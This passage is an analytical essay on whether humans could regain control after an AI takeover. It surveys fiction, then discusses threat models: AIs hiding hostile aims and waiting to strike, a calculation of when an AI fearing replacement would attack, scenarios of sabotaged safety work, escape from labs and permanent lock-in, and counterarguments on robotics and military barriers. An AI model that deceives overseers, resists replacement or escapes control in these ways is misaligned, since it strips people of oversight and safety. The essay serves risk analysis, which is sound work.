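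Neo can bargain because the machines need something only he can provide. By the time they have to keep their side of the deal, he has already provided it and is apparently dead. The films never show how people could punish the machines for breaking the deal, and even the program that helped arrange the peace expects it to last only as long as it can. In the fourth film, *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), a power shortage has set the machines fighting among themselves, and most people are still in the pods. The truce gives people partial agency, but its terms depend on circumstances they do not control.

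### The rebels repair what they broke

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), machines with no plans of their own do nearly all the work in a future United States. A computer called EPICAC XIV calculates how much of everything the country needs, and a small class of managers and engineers keeps the system running. Everybody else has a house, food and a television, but can work only in the army or a corps that mends roads. Paul Proteus, who manages a factory in the city of Ilium, becomes the public face of a secret society that wants to give people their work back.

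The society starts an uprising. It fails in most places, but in Ilium the crowd takes over and smashes machines of every kind, including useful ones the leaders had meant to spare. Before they surrender, the leaders walk through the ruins and find people gathered around a broken vending machine that sells an orange drink hardly anyone likes. Some men are repairing it for the pleasure of the job, and the crowd is delighted when it works.

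The rebels in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* want to feel useful, and in a city full of broken machines, the most obvious way to be useful is to repair them. No single repair gives anyone else power, but enough repairs would bring back the world the rebels have just overthrown. They had planned the revolt in much more detail than what people would do the next day. Lasher, their chief strategist, admits that he never expected to win and mainly wanted to put a protest on record. The victors in *Dune*, by contrast, banned thinking machines and gave skilled people other work.

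### Nobody knows how to live without the machine

Unlike the people of Ilium, the people in *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) cannot mend what they depend on. Each lives alone in an underground room, where the Machine supplies air, food and music, and they talk to one another through screens. After a Great Rebellion long ago, the authorities expelled the rebels to the surface, where the air kills people used to life below, and left their bones around the exits as a warning.

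When E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" begins, hardly anyone wants to rebel. Officials kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, because strong people would be unhappy indoors. People think it vulgar to see things for themselves, and some have begun to pray to the instruction manual. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads the story as partly about people's shrinking ability to imagine a different reality and share it with others. One man, Kuno, sets out to regain his sense of distance and his strength. He walks up and down a railway platform, and exercises until he can hold a pillow at arm's length for several minutes. He then climbs a forgotten ventilation shaft to the surface, where he sees that people are living. The Machine's repair equipment drags him back. When he tells his mother, Vashti, she thinks he is mad.

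In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Machine has no evident mind. It fails because the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, breaks down, not because anyone defeats it. Each worker understands his own duties but knows less and less about his neighbour's, and no one understands the whole. When Vashti complains about faults in her music, one committee promises to forward her complaint to another. People get used to foul bathwater and mouldy food. They protest when their beds stop appearing, but sympathise with the Mending Apparatus once the committee confesses that it needs repair itself. Late in the crisis, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station works, though it is in France. When the Machine stops, everyone underground dies.

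Forster published this story decades before anyone had built an electronic computer. Critics mostly ignored it for much of the twentieth century, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, which now finds its world unsettlingly like our own. Forster was right about people talking through screens, but that does not make the collapse he described more likely. It requires every community on Earth to depend on one system with no local backup, and nobody to have kept the old skills even as a hobby. A much smaller loss of skill can still make it hard to recover control.

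In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the exiles on the surface survive. As she is dying, Vashti predicts that "some fool will start the Machine again", and Kuno replies that humanity has learnt its lesson. The end of Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, where a crowd gathers around a broken vending machine as it is repaired after the revolt, suggests that Vashti may have been right.

### The remedy comes after everyone is dead

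In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), people find a way to stop the machines, but it takes too long. Ted Faro's company sells military robots that can copy themselves and consume plants and animals as fuel. He has them built without a back door, a hidden way for the makers to regain access, so that no one can hijack them. In the 2060s one swarm stops obeying orders. Elisabet Sobeck, an engineer, works out that the swarm will strip the Earth of life in little more than a year, and that finding the shutdown code will take decades.

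Her plan therefore assumes that everyone will die. Her team builds an AI called GAIA, which will keep searching for the code, switch off the robots, make the planet habitable again and raise new people from stored embryos. Military leaders tell the public that the project is a secret weapon, and huge numbers of people die delaying the swarm, even though the plan cannot save them. GAIA eventually succeeds, but Faro has deleted the archive that would have educated the new people, so they grow up in tribes that know almost nothing about what happened.

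Faro settled the outcome when he chose to sell robots that nobody could switch off, so the point of no return came before any sign of trouble. The swarm didn't need to outwit anyone. The species gets another chance, but none of the people who lost control regain it, so whether humanity recovers control depends on who counts as humanity. Their successors depend on GAIA without knowing that it exists, and one of its component programs breaks away and nearly destroys all life a second time.

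### Living between rival AIs

David Pulver's *Reign of Steel* (1997), a setting for the role-playing game GURPS, begins after the machines have won. In 2031 an AI called Overmind becomes self-aware in Manila and decides that humanity will destroy both itself and the machines. It secretly awakens other AIs, which release a series of engineered diseases. The AIs then "discover" cures for some of the milder ones, so governments give them more resources, which they use to make worse diseases. Open war follows, and by about 2037 only 40 million people are left.

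The victors then disagree about whether to exterminate people or enslave them, and about how to use the planet. To avoid fighting each other, they divide the world into 18 zones, each run by one AI. People survive because the rulers want different things. The AI in London ignores anyone who stays away from its facilities, while the one in Moscow employs people to help preserve libraries and museums. Some AIs secretly help resistance groups in their rivals' territory. People in the eastern United States believe they still live in an independent country with a tame computer, but the other AIs regard that computer as the zone's ruler.

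These gaps are narrow. By 2047 the population has fallen to 31 million, a decline of about 2.5% a year since the war, which would halve it roughly every 27 years. The rivalry has therefore slowed the killing but not stopped it. A resistance group that relies on one AI for weapons must also expect the supply to end when that AI settles the quarrel. The AIs have already made agreements, including a ban on creating new rivals.

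A role-playing game has to give its players something to do, so Pulver had good reason to leave room for resistance. His mechanism is still more believable than a single exposed antenna, because AIs with different goals could come into conflict without any of them making a mistake. However, they might also find that sharing the world serves them better than fighting over it.

### What people can still do

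Few of these characters can win, but most can do something, and their options depend on the AI as well as on their courage. Refusal works only if the AI wants consent. Underhill's refusal to sign the humanoids' form makes no difference because they can close his business without his signature. Neo's refusal matters more because the machines expected the saviour to cooperate.

People can escape only to a place that the AI cannot reach or does not care about. Kuno gets out for a few hours. Sledge has fled from planet to planet for almost fifty years, and the humanoids have followed him to each one. Those who escape for good may regain full control of their own lives, as the people living on the surface in Forster's story seem to have done, but everyone they left behind remains powerless.

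Bargaining works only if the AI needs something and has a reason to keep its word. Forbin wins a little privacy from Colossus because it wants him alive and working, but he gets no say in anything it considers important.

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is the extreme case. AM, an AI that grew out of three military supercomputers, has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive underground and tortures because it hates its makers. They have nothing to bargain with because AM wants only their pain. But AM cannot bring back the dead. When it is off guard, one prisoner, Ted, kills his four companions with help from one of them to end their suffering. AM then turns him into a shapeless creature that cannot harm itself. Ted acts freely and defeats AM in the only way still possible, but his act brings nobody closer to self-government.

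### Failures that more force would not prevent

The rebels in *The Terminator* and *Robopocalypse* mostly need better weapons, better information or a way to reach the enemy's centre, and so do Forbin and Sledge. Forbin and Sledge's defeats depend on how far ahead the author lets the AI think. A slightly less watchful Colossus would have lost its missiles.

Forster's Vashti does not want to be free of the Machine and could not live without it, so better weapons would not have helped her. They also would not have stopped the people of Vonnegut's Ilium from mending their machines. In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, more soldiers could give Sobeck only a few extra weeks when she needs decades. These failures of will, skill and timing would remain even if the machines were slow and stupid, and in all three stories the machines have no strategy. An argument that AI will never be clever enough to outwit humanity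 therefore does not rule out these failures.

These failures can also make each other worse. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Great Rebellion took place when people still wanted to fight, but the Machine was strong enough to expel them. Generations later it was falling apart, and anyone with the right knowledge might have repaired it on new terms or led people to the surface. By then only Kuno, who had spent months training to climb a ladder, wanted to leave.

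## The case that control, once lost, cannot be recovered

In novels where humans never regain control, a single problem usually stops them, such as a watchful computer or a forgotten skill. Researchers who think people could never recover control describe several problems that would occur together. An AI able to plan would avoid open conflict until it expected to win. By then it would have copies in many places, so no single strike could destroy it. After winning, it would grow faster than any opponent. If it ruled the whole world, no free country would remain to help the rest. And because an AI regime need not age, die or face a succession dispute, its rule might last indefinitely.

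The case rests on estimates of computing power, comparisons with human wars and governments, and detailed stories about how a takeover might go.

### Why an AI would wait

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out much of this case in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He compares AI systems that want to overthrow people with the population of a country before a revolution. Most would-be rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, and behave like loyal citizens until they see a chance to act together. The AI systems would likewise mostly do their jobs well, and people would respond by running more of them and giving them more to do. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as individual systems that try to steal or lie, but doubts that these would make the world stop using AI.

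If he is right, people would never fight the wars they were likely to win, because the AI would not start them. A government that planned to act firmly once AI systems turned hostile would be waiting for a moment the AI had chosen.

This conclusion holds only if the AI judges its chances well. Human leaders often start wars they lose, and an AI would have no earlier takeovers to learn from. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait for a safe moment, and people stopped them, though the agents were not attempting a takeover.

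An AI might also strike early because it fears replacement. Developers regularly retire their models, and the next model may have different goals. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning now, and would have a 90% chance in two years if it were still running. Call the chance that people replace it before then *q*. If the AI regards replacement as no worse than a failed attack, it should wait only if

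(1 − *q*) × 0.9 > 0.2,

which means that *q* must be below about 78%. An AI that felt almost sure of replacement would do better to attack while it was weak. People would probably defeat it, and the attempt would give them an unmistakable warning about its successors.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes one way an AI could escape this dilemma. In its scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that help to build their own replacements. One system, Agent-4, secretly designs the next, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and holds back research that might produce a successor it does not want. Individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, since the group's aims will survive them. Agent-4 can therefore gain power by being replaced, and it has no reason to hurry.

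However, Agent-4 can do this only because it works out how to give a more capable system the goals it intends, which its makers failed to do, and it does so in secret on the company's own computers. An AI that could not solve this problem in secret would still have a reason to strike early. The objection is therefore a reason to think people are more likely to get a warning from some weaker system first, but they would still not be protected from a system that has learnt to choose its successor.

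### How AIs no cleverer than people could win

Arguments about takeover often assume superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Karnofsky tries to argue without that assumption. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, and asks how many copies its makers could run.

He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that such an AI might need. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training would therefore be enough for

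10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 320 million years of work. This would allow roughly 300 million copies to run for a year, equal to more than 5% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on the same machines, so the number could soon reach billions.

The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Karnofsky used a running cost of about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her central figure and the same training cost, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. He points out that using all her central estimates would produce a larger number than his, although human-level AI would then arrive later. *AI 2027* has only 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 60 times as fast as a person, which is comparable to 18 million people working at normal speed. But each copy is also a better researcher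 than any human, so the smaller number isn't reassuring.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the computers, since most of the servers might be in a few places. He therefore thinks the AIs would first look for a "headquarters" where they could run servers and build equipment in safety. They might recruit people to rent the property, by threatening them or promising to treat them well later. They might also make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work, or make a deal with a government. Once they had several such sites, and hidden copies elsewhere, shutting down a single site would no longer stop them.

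Karnofsky thinks strict limits on the number of AIs would not remove the danger. If most of the world's computing power were left free of human-level AI, a single escaped system could copy itself onto that hardware. He quotes "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" as the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this situation.

The number of AIs matters only if they are on the same side. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for later essays. His argument makes it plausible that such a group could win, but it is not evidence that one would form. AIs with different makers might have different goals, and even a small difference could stop them from cooperating. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries would not help people if their AIs had more in common with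 one another than with their owners. Other writers take rivalry between AIs more seriously. For example, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins with a four-way race in 2027.

### When people lose their last chance in three scenarios

In *AI 2027*, people have a good chance to stop the takeover but don't take it. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, but each sign has a possible innocent explanation. With a Chinese competitor two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

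Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, and by December 2027 Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, senior legislators and military leaders. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it relies on good advice, lobbying and favours instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

The AI first cures diseases, ends poverty and persuades America and China to fill special zones with robot factories. The two countries' AIs also negotiate a treaty that replaces both AIs with a single system. The treaty is a bargain between the AIs at human expense, though people celebrate it as peace between the two countries. In the middle of 2030, the new system kills nearly everyone and hunts down the survivors. People lose their last chance to stop it about two and a half years before they see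 any violence, and trust in AI rises for most of that time.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which the committee votes to slow down and people remain in control. They don't claim to know how an AI smarter than any human would behave, and compare predicting its behavior to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Their scenario therefore illustrates how people could miss the chance to act without noticing, but it provides little evidence of how likely that is.

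In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a faster story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, an AI called U3 hides its aims from the company that made it, gains control of the company's computers and establishes itself elsewhere. People have lost by this stage, although they still see U3 as a great commercial success. War and disease later destroy the governments that might have organised a defence. A small number of people survive in enclosures that the AI maintains. They may live comfortably, but they can no longer influence humanity's future.

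Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are two of the best-known defenders of the view that people would get no second chance. In a scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a fictional AI called Sable secretly gets a copy of itself running outside the company that built it, so the company can no longer end the danger by switching off its own computers. Sable still needs human workers for a while, so it manipulates people and makes them more dependent on AI before it discards them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow this course. They argue that someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can expect to lose without knowing which moves will lead to the loss.

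Chess players start with equal forces, though, and skill cannot overcome a large enough disadvantage. The best chess program would lose to a competent club player if it started without its queen and both rooks. An AI that had just escaped from a laboratory might be in a similar position, with no factories, power stations or weapons. The chess comparison becomes more convincing as the AI gains resources, which is why all three scenarios give it months or years to do so unnoticed.

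These writers agree that people would lose their last chance before they saw a war, but their agreement is weak evidence. They know one another's work, and each assumes the AI can hide hostile aims from its makers.

### Whether people would unite once they were warned

Revolutions divide a country because some people expect to gain from them. An AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so people would have a strong reason to cooperate once they recognised the threat. They can also move from peace to war very quickly.

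Any effort to regain control would have to include the people who control the AI. In *AI 2027*, the people who most want to stop the project lack the power to do so. Someone leaks the evidence against Agent-4 to a newspaper, and foreign governments call for a pause. China later offers major concessions, and most Americans want to negotiate. The project continues anyway, because the president and OpenBrain's leaders think they are winning a race.

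Later, even ordinary citizens would have reasons to hesitate. In the scenario, people who have lost their jobs receive a generous income, and officials feel they cannot work without Agent-5's help. Hardly anyone believes the people who still warn of danger, because they have predicted several disasters that never came. Karnofsky adds that AIs could recruit human allies and acquire enough weapons to deter an attack on their headquarters, as some small countries do today.

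An open attack would remove most of these doubts, and people might then unite as never before. But if the AI had waited until it expected to win, they would unite too late. Hoping for unity is therefore most reasonable if a weak or impatient AI attacks first.

### Growth after the takeover

Human conquerors often grow weaker over time as they run short of soldiers and money and the people they have conquered learn to resist them. Those who think AI dominance would be permanent expect an AI's position to improve instead, because an AI with its own factories could use most of their output to build more factories.

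The world economy now doubles about every twenty years. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that an economy of robots under superintelligent management might double in about a year. They point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that plants and insects can multiply much faster. Suppose that the AI and its human opponents began with economies of equal size, and that the humans somehow kept up today's rate of growth. After ten years the AI's economy would be

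2¹⁰ ÷ 2^(10/20) ≈ 724

times as large as theirs.

The one-year figure is very uncertain, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge. With a doubling time of five years, the AI would be only about eight times as large after two decades. But it would grow at either rate, while people in hiding, or in settlements that the AI watched, would probably not have a growing economy at all. A resistance that spent years gathering strength would then fall further behind each year. This argument assumes that robots can replace human workers in mines, power stations and chip factories, which they cannot do today.

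Conquered people have also often relied on help from outside. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), cite Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without fighting. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. If AI ruled everywhere, there would be no outside army to help and no free society to serve as an example. In the *Dune* prequels, by contrast, people defeat Omnius from worlds that it never conquered.

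This makes the extent of the takeover matter a great deal. If AI dominated one country or continent, people elsewhere might still have their own armies, factories and computers, and they would have a strong reason to use them before the AI grew stronger than they were. The argument for permanence applies fully only after the AI has conquered or absorbed those places, as happens in *AI 2027* when the American and Chinese AIs merge.

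### Why survivors might not regain power

Many people doubt that an AI could kill everyone. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a forecasting tournament participant who thought this was the most common argument there against extinction. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and participants pointed out that large populations live in remote and harsh places. An AI might not bother to attack them, since they would pose no threat.

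AISafety.info replies that survivors could still die from the side effects of an AI's projects, even if the AI didn't hate them or think about them at all. Nuclear explosions and diseases have natural limits, but an industrial civilisation can keep spreading. A superintelligent AI might cover the land with power stations and data centres, heat the Earth with their waste, or use up the planet for raw materials.

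Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies ways to control untrustworthy AI, is less certain that everyone would die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of this, the takeover itself for about 5, and a deliberate wish to kill people for about 4. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. Expected deaths are therefore roughly

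0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt thinks that people might survive mainly because keeping them alive would take few resources. He estimates that it would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to preserve people could be enough. He thinks that AIs would probably have such a wish, or would expect somebody else to reward them for acting on it. A reader who replied to him put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt calls his own numbers guesses, and the wide disagreement suggests that nobody has a reliable way to estimate them.

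Recovery, though, depends more on why people survived than on how many did. The people in Greenblatt's hopeful cases survive because the AI spares them, and he defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power. The remote communities are safe from attack only while they pose no threat. If they began to rebuild an industrial civilisation, the AI would have reason to notice. It might be especially worried about people building a second superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that getting rid of people would be much easier than watching them well enough to prevent this for ever. The objection therefore weakens the case that the loss of control is permanent only if some survivors could gather strength without the AI knowing or caring.

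### A regime that need not end

Every human tyranny so far has ended or changed, which might suggest that people would only have to outlast an AI regime. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky named permanent lock-in as a weak point in his own arguments about AI and the long-term future, because he had no in-depth technical report to support it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years if AI could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They mostly consider institutions that people would set up on purpose, but much of their reasoning would apply equally to a regime set up by AI.

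Such an institution would need an accurate record of its goals. Digital systems can protect a record by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error between checks, and that errors are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail, which has a chance of about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003,

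or 3 in a million. With five copies it falls to about 1 in 100 million. Storing copies in different parts of the world would protect the record against fires and earthquakes as well. The institution could even store whole AI minds, and consult them when it was unsure how an old goal applied to a new situation.

The regime would also have to keep its AI systems pursuing those goals as they learnt new things. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could often reset systems to a version it had already tested, and could decide important questions by a majority vote among several fresh copies. If an idea kept changing the copies' views, the regime could ban it, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. The regime would then stagnate, but without rivals it could survive that.

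Human regimes have weaknesses that such an institution would lack. A new ruler may abandon the old one's policies, and Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But ageing may matter less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Many rulers fall because soldiers or police turn against them or refuse to defend them. A regime whose soldiers and police were all loyal AIs would not face that danger, and could run the economy without its subjects' cooperation.

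The regime could also afford to watch everyone. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour in 2022. Assigning an AI guard to one person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year, too much to do for everyone in the world. But they report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the annual cost per person to between $300 and $15,000. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the regime would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or escaping into space beyond its reach.

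Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in would be possible. They consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing revolt solid, but they are less sure that AI systems' values would remain stable. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift. They also worry that a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a computer attack that a more divided one would survive.

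They assume an institution that already has unchallenged power and can make as many loyal AIs as it likes. An AI that had taken over would first have to secure that loyalty, and even exact copies of itself might develop different goals after many years of doing different jobs.

A regime must also be extremely reliable to last for a very long time. One with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its average yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. But a regime that lasted only two centuries would be permanent for everyone alive when it began. Its fall might not help people either, because another AI could replace it, or the machines that kept people alive could stop working.

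### Which steps carry the argument

The claim that an AI would wait before attacking explains why people might lose the first fight, but not why they could not win a later one. Even an AI that attacked too early and won through luck or human mistakes could still grow, spread its copies and hunt down its opponents.

The case depends far more on the AI's growth after the takeover. That growth would let the AI fix the weaknesses it had when it took over, such as exposed data centres, unreliable human allies and a shortage of robots. If it could not grow without people's help, those weaknesses would last, and a small resistance might exploit them years later. Lock-in also depends on this growth, because a regime cannot guard against every threat until it is far more powerful than anyone else.

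The argument also assumes that the AIs would stay united. Finnveden and colleagues give reasons why a dominant institution could keep its own systems loyal, but Karnofsky simply supposes that AIs from different makers would join forces. If the AIs fought one another, people might gain time or leverage, but they could also die in the war.

Even if all of this is right, an AI that gained control of the world's governments might still need human workers for several years to run its power stations and make its computer chips.

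## The case that dominant AI would still depend on people

If an AI took over the world's governments tomorrow, people would still do most of the physical work that kept it running. Engineers repair the power stations and cooling systems that data centres depend on, miners dig up the raw materials for chips, and technicians keep the chip factories going. The Live Science opinion article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that an AI intelligent enough to understand this might realise that destroying its industrial support would be self-defeating.

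The case for continued dependence rests on how slowly mines and factories change, even if software could gain influence quickly by copying itself in minutes and advising every ministry at once. For some time after a takeover, AI would still need human workers, who could threaten to stop working or agree to work only in return for real authority. They would keep that leverage until AI became self-sufficient, meaning it could power, repair and reproduce its own hardware without human labour. Evidence about how long this would take comes from today's robots, armies and factories, and from forecasts that disagree by decades.

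### What self-sufficiency would require

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used, described the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. If every human suddenly died, such a population could keep copying itself indefinitely, using the chips, factories, power supplies and robots it already had.

A dominant AI could at first run more copies of itself on existing computers by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would need new hardware. To make that hardware without people, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to repair everything that wore out, including one another. Cotra says AI systems clearly can't do this today.

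Intelligence alone would not make an AI self-sufficient either, because it would also depend on what people had already built for it to use. An AI might know how to run a power station through robots, but if people died before installing any, it might struggle to build them before the electricity failed.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagrees. In their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

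Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human body. Walking and dancing are fairly easy for them, but picking up a delicate object without crushing it is hard, because it takes the many touch sensors and very precise movements of a hand. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week also needs somebody to fix it, whereas a human body heals after a small cut and can work for decades. Lee also points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. Their maker has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

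Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings keep a certain machine from failing.

Cotra replies that robots' bodies may be less of a problem than their control software, which is improving quickly. Companies also have a strong financial reason to train AI on what chip workers know, and a capable AI could fill gaps in that knowledge by reading, experimenting and learning from mistakes. She adds that AI might skip ordinary robots and design tiny machines that reproduce like living cells. Lee accepts that this might work but thinks it could take decades.

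Lee's examples show how slowly robots spread when a company must make a profit and satisfy regulators. Those delays would shrink for a dominant AI, which would need neither profit nor regulators' approval. But worn-out motors and missing knowledge would slow it just as they slow a company.

### RAND tested extinction, which is harder than dominance

A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also discusses AI's ability to carry on without people. Michael Vermeer, who led the study with Lathrop and Moon, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether one would try.

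The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter, because people live in too many places and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.

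Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to do this while evading international monitoring.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

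- the goal of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

The AI would need the last of the four capabilities, surviving without human support, because society would collapse before everyone was dead and the AI would still have to kill the survivors. The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail, though Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had them. The team analysed the scenarios without officials playing roles, so the analysis provides no evidence about how real governments would respond, although The Sociable calls the scenarios war games.

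The study is less relevant to recovery than its subject suggests, because an AI could dominate people without wanting them dead, and could put off learning to live without them. The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), pointing out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants.

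The Dutch example also supports the argument that a dominant AI would still depend on people. The Germans kept most of the population alive and governed through Dutch officials and police, whose work they needed. Conquering the Dutch was much easier than exterminating them would have been, but it left millions of people whom the occupiers could not easily replace. Allied armies later drove the occupiers out, but an AI that ruled everywhere would not have to face outside armies.

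### Why military force would be hard to seize

To rule, an AI would still need a way to stop armies from removing it. Cotra described one possibility after investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. As AI companies hand over more of their work to AI, a rogue group of agents might gain control of a company and the development of its future systems. By then, governments and armed forces might depend completely on those systems, which would allow the agents to seize military power.

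*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) replies to this account and to similar ones by Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now studies AI policy, thinks an AI would have to capture existing weapons, manufacture its own, or get commanders to order their forces not to fight. The AI could win over the commanders with threats or persuasion, or gain control of something as dangerous as the American nuclear arsenal.

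Steckler argues that capturing weapons would be much harder than breaking into computers. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its military equipment is physically secured, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

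Even drones depend on people, who still have to switch on the small ones and load many larger ones onto catapults. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that every uncrewed system in the war in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. One Ukrainian company supplies AI guidance for $300 a drone. But the best object-detection software that fits on a small device performs roughly 30% worse than laboratory versions, and more powerful computers would add weight and drain the battery.

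Armed forces also change slowly. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, and American nuclear command systems used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. In the Carnegie paper, Steckler identifies eight kinds of barrier to military AI, including technical problems, bureaucracy, shortages in industry and the need for testing. He expects that it would take a long time to remove enough of them for an AI takeover, and that people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

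A major war could shorten that time and might give an AI an opening. Steckler himself writes that a total war with an equally powerful enemy would lower most of the barriers, because governments would approve and pay for things they now delay. The weapons would still take time to build, because some technical and industrial problems would remain. For example, the United States would need to replace drone parts that are now made only in China.

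Steckler's evidence is strongest against the idea that AI could capture today's weapons. It is less relevant to an AI that governs through human commanders. A helicopter may have no internet connection, but its crew needs fuel, spare parts and orders, and an AI could influence all of these through the people who supply them. Crews would also have to realise that their orders no longer came from a legitimate government. In *Colossus*, the computer rules by threat and does not command any soldiers.

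He also argues that a takeover is unlikely because an AI would have to overcome so many obstacles at once. That makes any one route less likely to succeed, but another route might avoid some of the obstacles. If commanders stood down, for example, the AI wouldn't need to hack their helicopters.

Military forces that an AI had never controlled could still matter after a takeover. They would already have weapons, training and a chain of command, which the resistance fighters in *Robopocalypse* had to build from almost nothing. But these forces would lose much of that advantage as they ran out of ammunition and spare parts.

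### The limits of chips and networks

An AI would have to spread through computers before it could influence armies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) includes this warning among several alarming statements by current and former Anthropic staff that month. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress others.

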